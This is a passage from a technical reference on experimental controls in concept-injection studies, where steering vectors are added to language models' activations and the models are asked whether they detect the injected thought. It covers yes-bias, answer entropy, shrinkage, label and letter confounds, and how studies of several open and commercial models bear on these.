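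In an appendix to the same paper, they draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They describe a test with one control question, whether the model believes that 1+1=3, at layers 3, 6 and 9 and strengths 5, 10, 50 and 250. They again report 0.999 and −0.006 ± 0.033, but the second figure now describes only the control question. They take this figure as confirmation that the model's "yes" answers reflect "genuine sensitivity to the injected activation pattern".

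A value near zero can support either bias or sensitivity, depending on what it measures. If the control shift is near zero while the detection shift is large, the model is responding to something specific to the detection question. If the difference between the two shifts is near zero, the model is not responding to anything specific to that question. Hahami, Sinha and Jain plot one shift against the other in their main text, and all the points fall on the line where the two are equal, which supports bias.

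The appendix defines the control score as log p(Yes) − log p(No), so a score of zero means that the model is evenly split on whether 1+1=3. That would be a severe disturbance, not a sign that the injection had no effect on the control question. Two experiments with different layers, strengths and questions are also very unlikely to agree to the third decimal place. Most likely, the figures from the main experiment were attached to the wrong test. The appendix should not count as evidence of sensitivity.

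The correlation between detection shifts and control shifts cannot show whether an injection merely biases the model toward yes. If every detection shift were exactly 2 logits larger than the matching control shift, the correlation would be 1, but the net signal would be a substantial 2 logits. The correlation would also be 1 if every detection shift were ten times the control shift. A high correlation shows only that the two shifts rise and fall together across settings, as they would if stronger injections had more effect on everything. In the Llama experiment, the evidence for pure bias is the near-zero difference between the two shifts.

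### Questions closer to the real one

Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B Lindsey's 20 questions. For each model, they injected the ten concepts with the highest detection rates at 15 layers and five strengths, for 750 trials per question. Even without an injection, Qwen said yes when asked whether household fires can destroy diamonds and whether it could remember earlier conversations. Llama said yes to the diamond question. A question that a model gets wrong without an injection cannot serve as a control for that model, so vgel dropped every question where the probability of "yes" was above 1% without steering.

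The injections had little effect on answers to the other questions. Qwen's one clear exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", to which it answered yes in 22.7% of trials. This probably reflects a bias toward fruit more than a bias toward "yes", since Qwen's most common wrong guess about an injected concept was "apple". Llama's exception was a question about whether snakes have eyelids, to which it answered yes in 11.2% of trials.

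Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the same question about snakes as one of four "confusing" questions, which have a clear answer that people often get wrong. In their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, injections raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on confusing questions and up to 39.1 on the detection question, but changed it by less than 0.2 points on questions with an obvious answer. Under several of their prompts, the probability changed more on the confusing questions than on the detection question. An obvious factual question may therefore be too easy a test for a bias toward "yes", because the model is so sure of the answer.

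Another weakness of Lederman and Mahowald's percentages is that each one averages over 75 combinations of layer and strength. At many of these the model rarely detects anything, so the average could hide a bias at the settings where detection works. The published rates limit how large that bias could be. Qwen gave about ten "yes" answers in 6,000 trials to the eight factual questions other than those about diamonds and snakes. Even if all ten had come from a single combination, the rate over its 80 trials would have been only 12.5%.

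They also looked for pushes towards "yes" too weak to change the answer, using the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at each layer into logits as if that layer were the last. On the control questions, injections left the odds of "yes" at or below their normal level in most layers. On the detection question, the odds rose far above normal in the middle layers, even in trials where the model went on to deny an injection. A general push towards "yes" does not easily explain this difference.

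Lederman and Mahowald then made the control questions resemble the real one by keeping the structure of the standard trial and changing what the researcher claimed to be doing. In one version, the researcher claims to be able to alter whether the model has hands it can feel, says this will happen on half of the trials, and asks whether the model has them now. Other versions concern seeing visual images, touching things and seeing the user's face. At layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen said it could feel hands 29% of the time, and it said yes to the question about Trump and the cow in 16.3% of coherent responses. Lederman and Mahowald had picked layers and strengths at which Qwen seldom reported injections in another model, so this was not a bad setting for Qwen.

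Qwen's apparent ability to detect injections depends heavily on which of these questions is the control. At layer 30, Qwen claimed detection in 53.9% of its responses, averaged over the strengths. The table gives the sensitivity d′ for each control, calculated using the perturbed model's rate of "yes" on that control as its false-positive rate.

| Control question | "Yes" under injection | d′ |
|---|---|---|
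| Eight factual questions, pooled | 0.2% | 3.0 |
| Trump and the cow | 16.3% | 1.1 |
| Hands the model can feel | 29% | 0.7 |

These values are rough because the rates come from somewhat different settings, but replacing the factual questions with the hands question removes more than three quarters of the apparent sensitivity.

A control worded like the real question is stricter than an unrelated factual question because it leaves the model with fewer other reasons to say no. A model has plenty of evidence from training that people cannot breathe underwater, so a modest bias toward yes will not change its answer. The same bias could change its answer about whether somebody injected a thought a moment ago, because it has no evidence from training about that. An injection might also make the model more willing to go along with the researcher's story in the standard trial, and a factual question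 without that story cannot test for this.

The framing alone does not seem to make the model say yes. In vgel's control, the vector was active throughout the researcher's introduction and the long document on introspection, but the answers to the factual questions that followed barely changed. The bias that Lederman and Mahowald found may appear only when the question is about the strange event itself. However, the two experiments used different Qwen models, and vgel switched off the injection before asking the question, so the difference in results could have other causes.

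### Interpreting the answers

Control questions can rule out a bias toward saying yes to everything. Opus 4.1, Qwen3-235B and Llama 405B all claimed to detect injections while answering almost all the unrelated questions correctly, so something else must explain their detection claims. A narrower bias is harder to rule out. Qwen's answers about hands and the cow suggest that an injection makes it more willing to affirm odd claims in this format, which probably produces some of its detection claims too.

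Lederman and Mahowald argue that a general bias toward saying yes does not explain all of the model's reports of injected thoughts. At the layers they consider trustworthy, the model claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it made any of the false claims. They suggest that the model is more willing to affirm things an experimenter really can do than impossible bodily experiences, which they regard as consistent with some access to its own states. But a bias that grows with the plausibility of the claim would produce the same ranking without any such access. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need a false claim that the model finds, before any injection, as believable as the claim about injected thoughts.

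A control that resembles the real question can also count real detections as bias. If Qwen detects something unusual in its processing after a researcher has told it that he may have given it hands, "yes" is a reasonable guess, although it is false. The 29% could therefore include misinterpreted detections as well as bias, and subtracting all of it would then underestimate what the model can detect. The cow question is less open to this objection because a disturbance in the model is poor evidence about a cow.

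Factual questions avoid the problem, but they cannot distinguish access to a particular thought from a general sense that something is wrong, because both would lead to the same answers. A model that fails the control may still have information about the injection. In Llama-3.1-8B, the yes/no answers reflected only the general shift, but the model could often identify which of ten sentences had received the injection.

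## Does an injection only make the model less certain?

An injection can move a model that normally answers "no" towards "yes" without favouring "yes" itself. If the injection weakens the model's preference between answers, whatever the question, the model becomes less certain of its "no" and sometimes answers "yes" instead. Lindsey tested for this only by counting answers, and a large loss of confidence may not show up in a count.

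### Measuring answer entropy

Answer entropy is how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. The researcher takes the logits of the answer options alone, converts them into probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1, and computes

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in bits. The result is 0 when one option has all the probability. It reaches its maximum when all options are equally likely, which is 1 bit for "yes" and "no" and 3.46 bits for the eleven answers (ten positions and "none") in the task that Zou and colleagues used.

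With two options, the entropy H depends on the size of the yes/no logit difference L but not on its sign, so values of −4 and +4 both give 0.13 bits. An injection that turns a firm "no" into an equally firm "yes" leaves H unchanged, and a loss of certainty alone could not produce that reversal. This is a reason to record both L and H.

Researchers can also apply the formula to every token in the vocabulary, as *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) does at each position of a text. If m is the share of probability that falls on the answer options, the two measures are related by

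H(vocabulary) = h(m) + m·H(options) + (1 − m)·H(other tokens)

where h(m) is the entropy of the split between the options and everything else. Suppose "yes" and "no" together have 99% of the probability, the entropy between them is 0.13 bits, and the entropy among the other tokens is 6 bits. The vocabulary entropy is then 0.27 bits. If an injection cuts the share of "yes" and "no" to 40% and changes nothing else, the vocabulary entropy rises to 4.6 bits, while the answer entropy stays at 0.13. The model has become much less likely to give a yes-or-no answer, but no less certain which of the two it would give.

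To track uncertainty trial by trial, the researcher runs each prompt, including the control questions, with and without the injection and records L, m and both entropies at the first position of the answer. These measurements are harder with commercial models, because some vendors report probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) groups the remaining probability into one "other" token, which makes the computed entropy slightly too low. A strong injection could increase this error by spreading more probability outside the list, and it could also push "yes" off the list.

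Entropy also depends on the text the model is processing. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a median vocabulary entropy of about 0.03 bits when Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct processed its own chat replies, and 2.5 bits when it processed web pages. A detection question and a control question therefore need the same chat format and similar preceding text, or their entropies will differ even without an injection.

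### A simple model of shrinkage

*Introspection or confusion?* suggests why a disturbance might look like detection. The yes/no logit difference averages around zero over many questions, so on a question where it is very negative, a random disturbance will probably bring it closer to zero. The post reports the same pattern in Qwen and Llama models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and random vectors had a similar effect to concept vectors.

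The following model, made for this reference and not taken from the literature, separates that drift from the other possible effects:

L₁ = cL₀ + b + d

Here L₀ is the logit difference without an injection, and L₁ is the difference with one. The factor c shrinks the original preference, ranging from 1 (no loss of certainty) to 0 (no original preference left). Yes-bias, b, is the same for every question. Any further effect on the question about the model's own state is d, which is zero for control questions.

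Suppose an injection halves every preference and does nothing else, so that c = 0.5 and b = d = 0.

| | Detection question | Factual question |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference without injection | −4 | −10 |
| Logit difference with injection | −2 | −5 |
| Shift | +2 | +5 |
| Share of "yes" | 1.8% → 11.9% | 0.005% → 0.7% |
| Answer entropy | 0.13 → 0.53 bits | 0.0007 → 0.06 bits |

In a count of answers, "yes" becomes more than six times as common on the detection question while the factual answer still reads as "no", even though the factual question has moved further. A stronger injection with c = 0.35 would raise "yes" to about 20% on the detection question and only 3% on the factual one. At that 3% rate, more than one in five control experiments with 50 trials would show no "yes".

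Comparing raw logit shifts instead gives the opposite error. The net signal from the previous section is 2 − 5 = −3, as if the injection had made the model worse at detecting it, although nothing specific to the detection question happened. In general,

net signal = d − (1 − c)(L₀ of the detection question − L₀ of the control question)

so in this example a real effect of 3 logits would produce a score of zero. The changes in entropy are no better as a basis for comparison, since they are 0.40 and 0.06 bits for the same proportional loss.

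The last term disappears when both questions start at the same logit difference. A control for a detection question at −4 should therefore start near −4, so most obvious falsehoods are unsuitable. Two controls with opposite baselines can also separate shrinkage from yes-bias. If one starts at −4 and the other at +4, shrinkage moves them towards each other, while yes-bias moves both in the same direction. The average of their shifts is then b, and half the difference between the shifts is 4(1 − c). With more controls, a researcher can plot shift against baseline and fit a line with slope c − 1 and intercept b. The detection question's vertical distance from that line estimates d.

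Raising the sampling temperature gives another comparison, and it requires no injection. Dividing every logit by a temperature of 2 has exactly the same effect as c = 0.5 with no bias, so it shows how many "yes" answers a loss of certainty alone would produce.

The model is crude because c may differ between two questions with the same baseline. A "no" that rests on a well-known fact may change less under injection than a "no" that comes from assistant training. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggested that injection may interact with uncertainty, because answers to their questions about common misconceptions shifted much more than answers to their easy ones.

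Shrinkage plausibly comes from the rescaling that a model applies to the residual stream before computing its logits. Suppose the added vector is perpendicular to the existing one and equally long. Their sum is 1.41 times as long, so rescaling it to the standard length shrinks the original vector to 71% of its former length. If we ignore the layers in between, this gives c = 0.71, and the added vector contributes to b.

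Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that when the experimenter adds the vector at every token position and keeps increasing its strength, the logits stop depending on the prompt. In the terms used here, c falls to zero and every yes/no question ends at the same value, which the vector determines. That value need not be zero, so a very strong injection can leave the model certain of an answer unrelated to the question. In their experiments, strong steering concentrated the probability on a few tokens, many of them related to the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy. The proof does not cover injections at only a few earlier tokens.

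Shrinkage does not fit all the evidence for answer bias either. In Hahami and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B experiment, the detection question started at −3.96, and injections at layer 8 and later moved it further from zero on average.

### Fourteen models and the inverted questions

Sridharan looked for this drift in 14 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. The experiment used vectors for 50 nouns, seven evenly spaced layers in each model and five injection strengths. Sridharan calculated the net signal for each model, using factual questions as controls. The mean was +0.01 logits, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to +0.16.

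Individual models had large scores in both directions. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored +4.14 and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model +3.27, while OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model −2.83. These effects cancel out in the mean, so a mean near zero does not show that injections affect both kinds of question equally in a typical model. The interval is also too narrow to describe models in general. If the 14 models are the sample, those four scores alone imply a margin of at least ±1 logit. The published interval probably comes from counting each pairing of a model with a concept as a separate observation.

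The difference in baseline between the detection and factual questions can account for most of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score. Without an injection, its logit difference was −2.4 on the detection question and −8.9 on the factual questions. Injections raised these by 0.72 and 3.55 on average, which is 30% and 40% of the distance to zero. If injections only shrink the logit difference on the factual questions, c is about 0.60 and the predicted score is −2.59. The observed score is −2.83, which leaves about −0.24 for d.

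As injection strength rose from 3.5 to 6, the model's score fell from −2.09 to −3.56. Sridharan interprets this as a sign that stronger steering adds indiscriminate disruption, but a falling c would produce the same trend. The large positive scores are also ambiguous, because shrinkage produces a positive score whenever the detection question starts further below zero than the factual questions.

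Sridharan then plotted the average shift for each question against its baseline. The questions with the most negative baselines shifted most towards "yes". Sridharan read the logits from a single deterministic run, so measurement noise does not explain this pattern. Noise can otherwise produce it on its own, because an unusually low reading tends to be followed by a higher one.

The correlation between the detection and factual shifts also depends on the layer of the injection. In an 8-billion-parameter model, it was 0.40 when the injection came 14% of the way through the layers and 0.996 when it came at 97%. An injection so close to the output leaves the model almost no layers in which to process it differently for the two questions, so a high correlation there is weak evidence that the model cannot detect injections.

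To separate shrinkage from yes-bias, Sridharan inverted the questions so that the normal answer became "yes". The detection question became "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" and the factual questions became, for example, "Is the Earth round?" The table shows which way each effect should move the answer if the model normally answers correctly.

| Question | Yes-bias | Shrinkage | Detection |
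|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | Towards "yes" | Towards "yes" | Towards "yes" |
| Is the Earth flat? | Towards "yes" | Towards "yes" | No change |
| Was this a control trial? | Towards "yes" | Towards "no" | Towards "no" |
| Is the Earth round? | Towards "yes" | Towards "no" | No change |

The averages for individual models were mixed, but when Sridharan arranged the questions by baseline logit difference, large positive and large negative differences both moved towards zero. Yes-bias alone cannot explain movement in both directions. Sridharan suspects that injections combine at least two effects.

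The inverted detection question does little on its own to separate detection from shrinkage, because both predict a move towards "no". It needs to be compared with an inverted factual question that has the same baseline.

Sridharan concludes that a general disturbance explains these models' reports better than privileged access does, partly because naming the injected concept in the question made no difference in another test. The logit results support the narrower conclusion that baselines predict much of the shift, so the uncorrected scores are weak evidence about whether d is zero. Lederman and Mahowald's results for two larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, are also evidence against shrinkage in those models. Shrinkage should have raised the odds of "yes" on the control questions, but those odds were at or below normal in most layers.

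### Confusion or detection in Qwen

*Introspection or confusion?* raises the same objection to vgel's experiment, in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model seemed to detect injections without failing its control questions. It argues that strong steering always drives the logit difference towards zero, and that vgel might have picked layers where the control happened to hold.

vgel replied that the injection covered the middle third of the layers, chosen before the experiment, and that the amount of noise depends on its strength. At a strength of 500, a vector for bread did make the model answer "yes" half the time, but it did so on the control questions as well. This is what the shrinkage model predicts when c and b are both near zero. At 20, the strength vgel used, the control answers stayed at "no". Unlike the author's experiments, vgel's also had no vector active during the answer.

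The size of vgel's effect is a better argument than any of these. Shrinkage alone can bring a logit difference up to zero but not past it, so it cannot raise "yes" above 50%. With the vector for "cat", the probability of "yes" on the detection question ended slightly above 50%. The logit differences on the control questions started much further from zero and moved only about a third as far. If b is not negative and c is at most 1, d is roughly 3.4 to 4.3 logits, based on the figures given earlier. Correcting for shrinkage therefore makes the apparent detection signal larger.

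vgel also described a version of the prompt that gave the wrong location for the injection. There, "yes" started at 3% instead of 0.8%, but its logit shift was only half as large. vgel used this to argue against the idea that steering confuses the model more when it is already less sure of its "no". Shrinkage makes a different prediction, namely that the question starting nearer zero should move less, in this case by 28%. The observed reduction is larger than that, but it is in the direction that shrinkage predicts.

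In another of vgel's tests, replacing the model with a fine-tuned version produced a shift similar to the one from steering with a vector for the same trait. vgel expects fine-tuning to add much less noise than steering, so noise is unlikely to have caused both shifts.

The post's author proposed asking the model whether the injection was at the beginning or the end of the prompt, because the two cases carry similar amounts of noise. This test worked surprisingly well, and the author came to accept that something like introspection was going on. Shrinking every logit by the same positive factor never changes their order, so it cannot turn a wrong choice into a right one. With random sampling, it only moves accuracy closer to chance.

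Models can even locate disturbances that have no meaning. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and Kitts (2026) disturbed a model's activations on one sentence of a text, either by dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero, or by adding random noise. Eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters could identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers also ruled out the obvious uncertainty cue, that the model found the disturbed sentence less probable.

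By contrast, when Zou and colleagues replaced their concept vectors with random vectors of the same length, the models located the random vectors less often than chance. Among other differences between the experiments, Zou and colleagues altered a single token and chose the injection strength to suit concept vectors.

### Uncertainty as a confound or a cue

Controls with matched baselines can separate a general loss of certainty from an effect on the detection question alone, but they cannot show what causes the second effect. One possible cause is uncertainty itself. If an injection makes the model less certain, a later part of the model might detect that change and produce "yes" for that reason. Because uncertainty is an internal state, this would count as self-knowledge under the definition used here, even if the model had no information about the injected concept.

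A rise in entropy on a trial could be a confound, or it could be the cue the model uses for self-knowledge. The usual statistical remedy is to compare only trials with equal entropy. This works if entropy is a confound, but if entropy is the cue, the comparison removes that cue and the analysis would wrongly find no self-knowledge.

Models seem to use internal signs of confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions in the second far better than question difficulty did. Steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence reduced abstentions from 66.5% to 7.0%.

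The steering result is less conclusive than the size of the change suggests. The researchers built the vector by contrasting trials where the gap between the model's best answer and the option to abstain was large with trials where it was small. The vector may therefore directly push the model toward or away from abstaining, a problem that also affects concept injection.

When Ferrara asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whether its activations had been altered, it gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial, but it stated lower confidence when they had been. The confidence ratings separated altered from unaltered trials with a score of 0.647, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model may be detecting the alteration, or the alteration may lower its confidence in any answer. Asking for its confidence in an unrelated answer under the same alteration would test the second explanation.

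The most direct evidence that an internal measure of uncertainty can control a self-report comes from a different task. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct short summaries and asked whether it had written them. Without steering, the average probability of the answer "Me" was 0.85 for the model's own summaries and 0.16 for summaries written by humans. G. then steered the first 29 layers along a direction that tracks the entropy of the model's next prediction. Strong steering towards low entropy raised the probability of "Me" to about 0.99 for both kinds of summary, and strong steering towards high entropy lowered it to about 0.05 for both.

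The answers became firm claims and firm denials of authorship, whereas shrinkage would have moved them closer to an even split. The model behaved as though low uncertainty were a sign that it had written the summary. At each extreme, it gave nearly the same answer for the two kinds of summary, so strong steering changed how readily it said "Me" and also removed its ability to tell them apart.

The effect depended on where G. applied the steering. When G. steered only the tokens before the summary towards low entropy, the probability of "Me" for human summaries rose from 0.16 to 0.71, while the answers about the model's own summaries stayed roughly the same. Steering only the summary's tokens, in either direction, made the model deny writing its own summaries. About 90% of the effect came from a component that tracks average entropy over the preceding text, so a researcher who records entropy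 only at the answer could miss this average. G. also found that no single internal measure of entropy or surprise correlated with the answers above about 0.6, so the model probably uses other cues as well.

Not every self-report depends on the model's uncertainty. G. and Lindsey asked the same Llama model whether somebody else had written the beginning of its reply. They could reverse its answer by replacing the stored attention data for the user's question with data from a related question, which changed the topic the model had apparently intended to write about. They split this effect into a part that lay along the model's internal representations of entropy and surprise and a part that did not. The first part alone left the answer unchanged, while the second reproduced the full effect. The same split would show whether a "yes" after a concept injection depends on the model's internal measure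 of its own uncertainty.

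## Does the wording of the answer options produce the result?

Almost every result so far has depended on the words "yes" and "no". An injected vector can make a model more likely to choose one of them for reasons unconnected with the question, just as it can make the model more likely to choose the letter A or the first item in a list. If a model reports an injection because it has detected one, it should still report it when the answer words change. To test this, researchers can offer synonyms, shuffle which letter stands for which answer, or replace the answer words with arbitrary strings.

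### Synonym labels

A detection prompt might end with "Answer yes if you detect an injected thought and no if you do not." The synonym version ends with "Answer present if there is an injected thought and absent if there is not." The vector, layer and strength stay the same.

Changing the labels matters because the vector's direct effect on the answer depends on each word's row w in the unembedding matrix. The effect is α(w_yes − w_no)·v with the original labels and α(w_present − w_absent)·v with the new ones, which may be larger, smaller or opposite in sign. If reports of injections disappear under the new labels, the original result probably depended on the word "yes". Capitalization matters too, since "yes", "Yes" and "YES" are usually different tokens. Hahami and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to answer in capitals and read only the logits of "YES" and "NO".

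The experimenter learns less if the reports persist with synonym labels. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar rows, and a model may select agreement before it selects a word for it. A vector that makes the model more agreeable would raise "yes", "true", "correct" and "present" together. Synonym labels can therefore reveal a boost to one token but not to a whole meaning. The inverted questions in *Introspection or entropy* control for this better, because the word that reports an injection is "no".

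*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a study of injected pain states, uses the synonym "changed" in its main prompts, as the name of a field that the model fills in with true or false. The model then chooses a category from five options, which the experimenters shuffle for each task so that a preference for one place in the list doesn't bias the choice. Even with shuffling, a model biased toward agreement would still write "true" in the first field, and that answer could then lead it to pick a category that fits. This weakness matters little here because the study found that models do not report the injected pain.

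### Letter randomisation

For this control, the prompt lists the answers as options: "Which statement is true? (A) A researcher injected a thought. (B) Nobody injected a thought. Answer with one letter." On half the trials, the two statements swap places.

Let D be the logit of A minus the logit of B on an injection trial. Suppose that D is the sum of a preference for the letter A, written a, and a preference for the statement that reports an injection, written r. Then

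D₁ = a + r when A reports the injection

D₂ = a − r when B reports the injection

and so r = (D₁ − D₂)/2, whatever the value of a. The letter preference a may be a habit of the model, an effect of the vector, or both. It cancels as long as it stays the same when the statements change places.

The next table assumes that the model prefers A by 2 logits and shows how often it correctly reports an injection. In one column the model has detected nothing (r = 0), and in the other it has some evidence (r = 1).

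| | Nothing detected | Some evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A reports the injection | 88% | 95% |
| B reports the injection | 12% | 27% |
| Average of the two | 50% | 61% |
| Average if the model had no letter preference | 50% | 73% |

If A always means "injected", a model that detects nothing but chooses A on 88% of injection trials will have an 88% hit rate. Trials without an injection would reveal the bias if the model prefers A on those trials too, but not if the injected vector causes the preference. Using A for "injected" on half the trials and B on the other half brings the hit rate down to 50% in either case.

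Even after it cancels, the preference lowers the average in the right-hand column from 73% to 61%, because the model often picks A when its evidence supports the other answer. With a strong enough preference, a model that has real evidence would score close to 50%. Using the logits avoids this problem, because half the difference between D₁ and D₂ is exactly 1 in that column.

Randomising the letters on each trial balances them only on average. In 50 trials, A will stand for "injected" about 25 times, give or take 3 or 4. Running every trial under both assignments removes this imbalance and gives the pair of values that the formula uses.

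An average of 50% can also come from a model that picks options by their position. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose between early and late rewards. In one test, the model could take $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, and the prompt set a deadline of one, two or five years, so only the smaller sum would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, chose the smaller sum about half the time. When the experimenters changed the order of the options, it made the same choice in only 6%, 0% and 6% of pairs at the three deadlines, because it was nearly always choosing whichever option came first.

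Claude Haiku 4.5 had the opposite bias when the prompt gave no deadline. It chose the later reward in 100% of cases when that option came second and in 23% when it came first. The order of the options had a larger effect than the mild preference for waiting that the 62% average suggests. A study that balances the order of its options should therefore report the result for each order as well as the average.

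An answer option's letter normally matches its position, because A comes first. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the answer bias depended on position, and changing the labels from a and b to x and y made almost no difference. Randomising only the letters, with the statements in a fixed order, would not have revealed this position bias.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also traced which components of the model drive its choices, and they repeated the analysis with seven pairs of labels: A/B, a/b, 1/2, i/ii, One/Two, X/Y, and two symbols (a round bullet and a black square). They ran each pair with the options in both orders, kept the rest of the prompt fixed apart from the matching instruction, and averaged the scores. An effect that appears under all seven pairs is unlikely to come from a bias tied to one token. However, the average alone doesn't show that the effect appears under all seven, since a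 large effect under two pairs could produce a high average. Six of the seven pairs also have a natural order, so only the symbols would prevent the model from treating one label as the first.

### Label aliasing

Aliases go further by replacing the usual answer words with ones that have no ordinary meaning. The prompt might read: "In this task, dax means that you detect an injected thought, and wug means that you do not. Do you detect an injected thought? Answer dax or wug." The definitions are swapped on half of the trials.

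A direct push towards "yes" has no effect on the choice between "dax" and "wug". The vector may still favour one of the two strings, because α(w_dax − w_wug)·v is rarely exactly zero. Reversing the definitions cancels that push, just as it cancels a preference for A. An experiment therefore needs both the invented words and the reversal. If "dax" always meant an injection, a vector that favoured "dax" could produce reports of injection just as a push towards "yes" could.

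Models have fewer learned habits with invented aliases than with letters. They have seen many exams and numbered lists, and may have learned that some letters are more often correct. Aliases also need no list of options, so there is no first or last item to prefer.

Aliasing cannot exclude a bias that acts before the model chooses a word. If the injection makes the model more inclined to agree with the researcher's suggestions, the model could form the answer "yes" in its middle layers, convert it to its alias, and write "dax". It would have used the alias correctly, but the answer would still result from bias. A control question can detect this bias if it uses the same aliases, with "dax" for yes and "wug" for no.

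A failure under aliases is also ambiguous. The reports may have depended on the word "yes", or the perturbed model may no longer associate "dax" with its assigned meaning, so the experimenter has to check separately that the model has learned the aliases.

### Vectors that carry a letter

A steering vector can push a model toward an answer's letter, and one audit has measured this effect. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a vector using one assignment of letters to answers, then tested the same vector under other assignments. They used NormBank, a collection of everyday situations in which people have labelled behaviour as taboo, normal or expected. The prompts used to build the vector always offered A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. The researchers recorded activations just before the model's answer and subtracted the average for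 taboo cases from the average for expected cases, which gave a vector pointing from taboo to expected.

In the original lettering, C stands for "expected", so a push towards the meaning cannot be distinguished from a push towards the letter. If A instead means expected, B taboo and C normal, a vector that carries the meaning should favour A, while one that carries the letter should favour C. The table gives average results for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each number is the change in the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to the answer it was contrasted with, minus the effect of random vectors of the same length.

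| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Push towards the original letter | Push towards the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as in construction) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The vector's effect followed the letter rather than the meaning under all five new assignments of letters to labels. When every label had a new letter, the vector pushed the model slightly away from the meaning it was supposed to promote.

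A rough calculation from these figures separates the vector's effect into a letter part and a meaning part. It assumes that the two parts add, and that each leaves the option outside the contrast halfway between the other two. Under these assumptions, the cross-effects cancel over the three possible contrasts in the last three rows, where two labels swap and one stays the same. The averages of those rows give about 3.6 for the letter part and 0.9 for the meaning part. These estimates predict 4.5 for the original assignment, where the researchers observed 4.63. When all the labels move, they predict a push of −0.9 towards the meaning, where the researchers observed −0.33 and −0.97. So the vector did carry the intended meaning, but the letter contributed about four times as much to its effect.

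Gao and colleagues then varied letter and position independently. They combined the six assignments with six row orders and three sets of labels (A, B and C; X, Y and Z; 1, 2 and 3), which gave 108 versions of each item. The effect depended more on the letter than on the row in all four models. It was weaker with the other sets of labels but still present, so a vector built with C as its target also favoured Z and 3. Replacing one ordered set of labels with another is therefore an incomplete control, which is a reason to use labels that have no order.

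A vector's effect can follow either the letter of an answer option or its meaning, so a researcher cannot assume one or the other for a new vector. In the 108-version test, the Qwen model followed meaning more than letters, while the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models did the reverse. On a dataset of judgements about whether actions are bad, acceptable or good, the average effect followed meaning under all five new assignments.

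Most of the letter effect came from a small part of the vector. The researchers computed which directions in the activations most strongly change the model's preference among the letters, then split the vector into a part along those directions and a remainder. The part along those directions had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remainder produced 1.0%. Vectors adjusted to equal length followed meaning slightly more than letters halfway through the layers, but clearly followed letters at three quarters of the depth.

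The letter effect fell by 98% when the researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared. Most concept injection should therefore avoid this problem, because the usual prompt, "Tell me about dust", contains no answer options from which a vector could pick up a letter. The vector can still favor an answer word by accident, but not because of the prompt used to build it. Vectors for traits such as confidence are more likely to pick up a letter. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, built theirs from multiple-choice trials.

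Effects on lettered answers also do not always match effects on free text. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector made the models choose refusing options much more often in a lettered test but did not increase refusals in free text. The sycophancy vector made free-text answers more sycophantic but did not increase sycophantic choices in the lettered test.

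### Removing the wording from the vector

Instead of changing the labels, a researcher can edit the vector. If q is a direction of length one that represents some feature of the wording, the edited vector is

v′ = v − (v·q)q

which has no component along q. With several such directions, the researcher first makes them perpendicular to one another and then subtracts each component.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied this method to vectors for risk-taking in four open models. They measured self-report with two questionnaires and behaviour with two gambling tasks, in which the model decides how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon. They derived some vectors from task instructions such as "Flip as many cards as possible", and others from the model's own choices in the tasks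 or from descriptions of a risk-taking person.

A vector learned from an instruction to turn over many cards may encode "large number" as well as "take risks", and in the card task a large number counts as risky behaviour. The researchers therefore built twelve directions for such shortcuts, covering task wording, quantities, response format and agreement with questionnaire items, and removed them from the vectors.

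| Source of the vector | What it changed | Share of the effect left after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Behaviour | 32% |
| The model's own choices | Behaviour | 74% |
| Instructions, risk descriptions or personality profiles | Self-report | 64–66% |

Before the quantity directions were removed, only the vectors from task instructions seemed to change both what the models said about risk and what they did. Removing those directions eliminated most of the vectors' effect on behaviour, and the rest was no longer distinguishable from the effect of random vectors at any strength that Kocielnik and colleagues tried. Reported and actual risk-taking had moved together largely because of wording.

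The result of removal is ambiguous because turning over many cards is part of what taking a risk means in that task, so some of the lost 68% may have been genuine content. Removal also covers only known shortcuts, while reversing the labels cancels any fixed preference for one label over the other, even one that nobody suspected.

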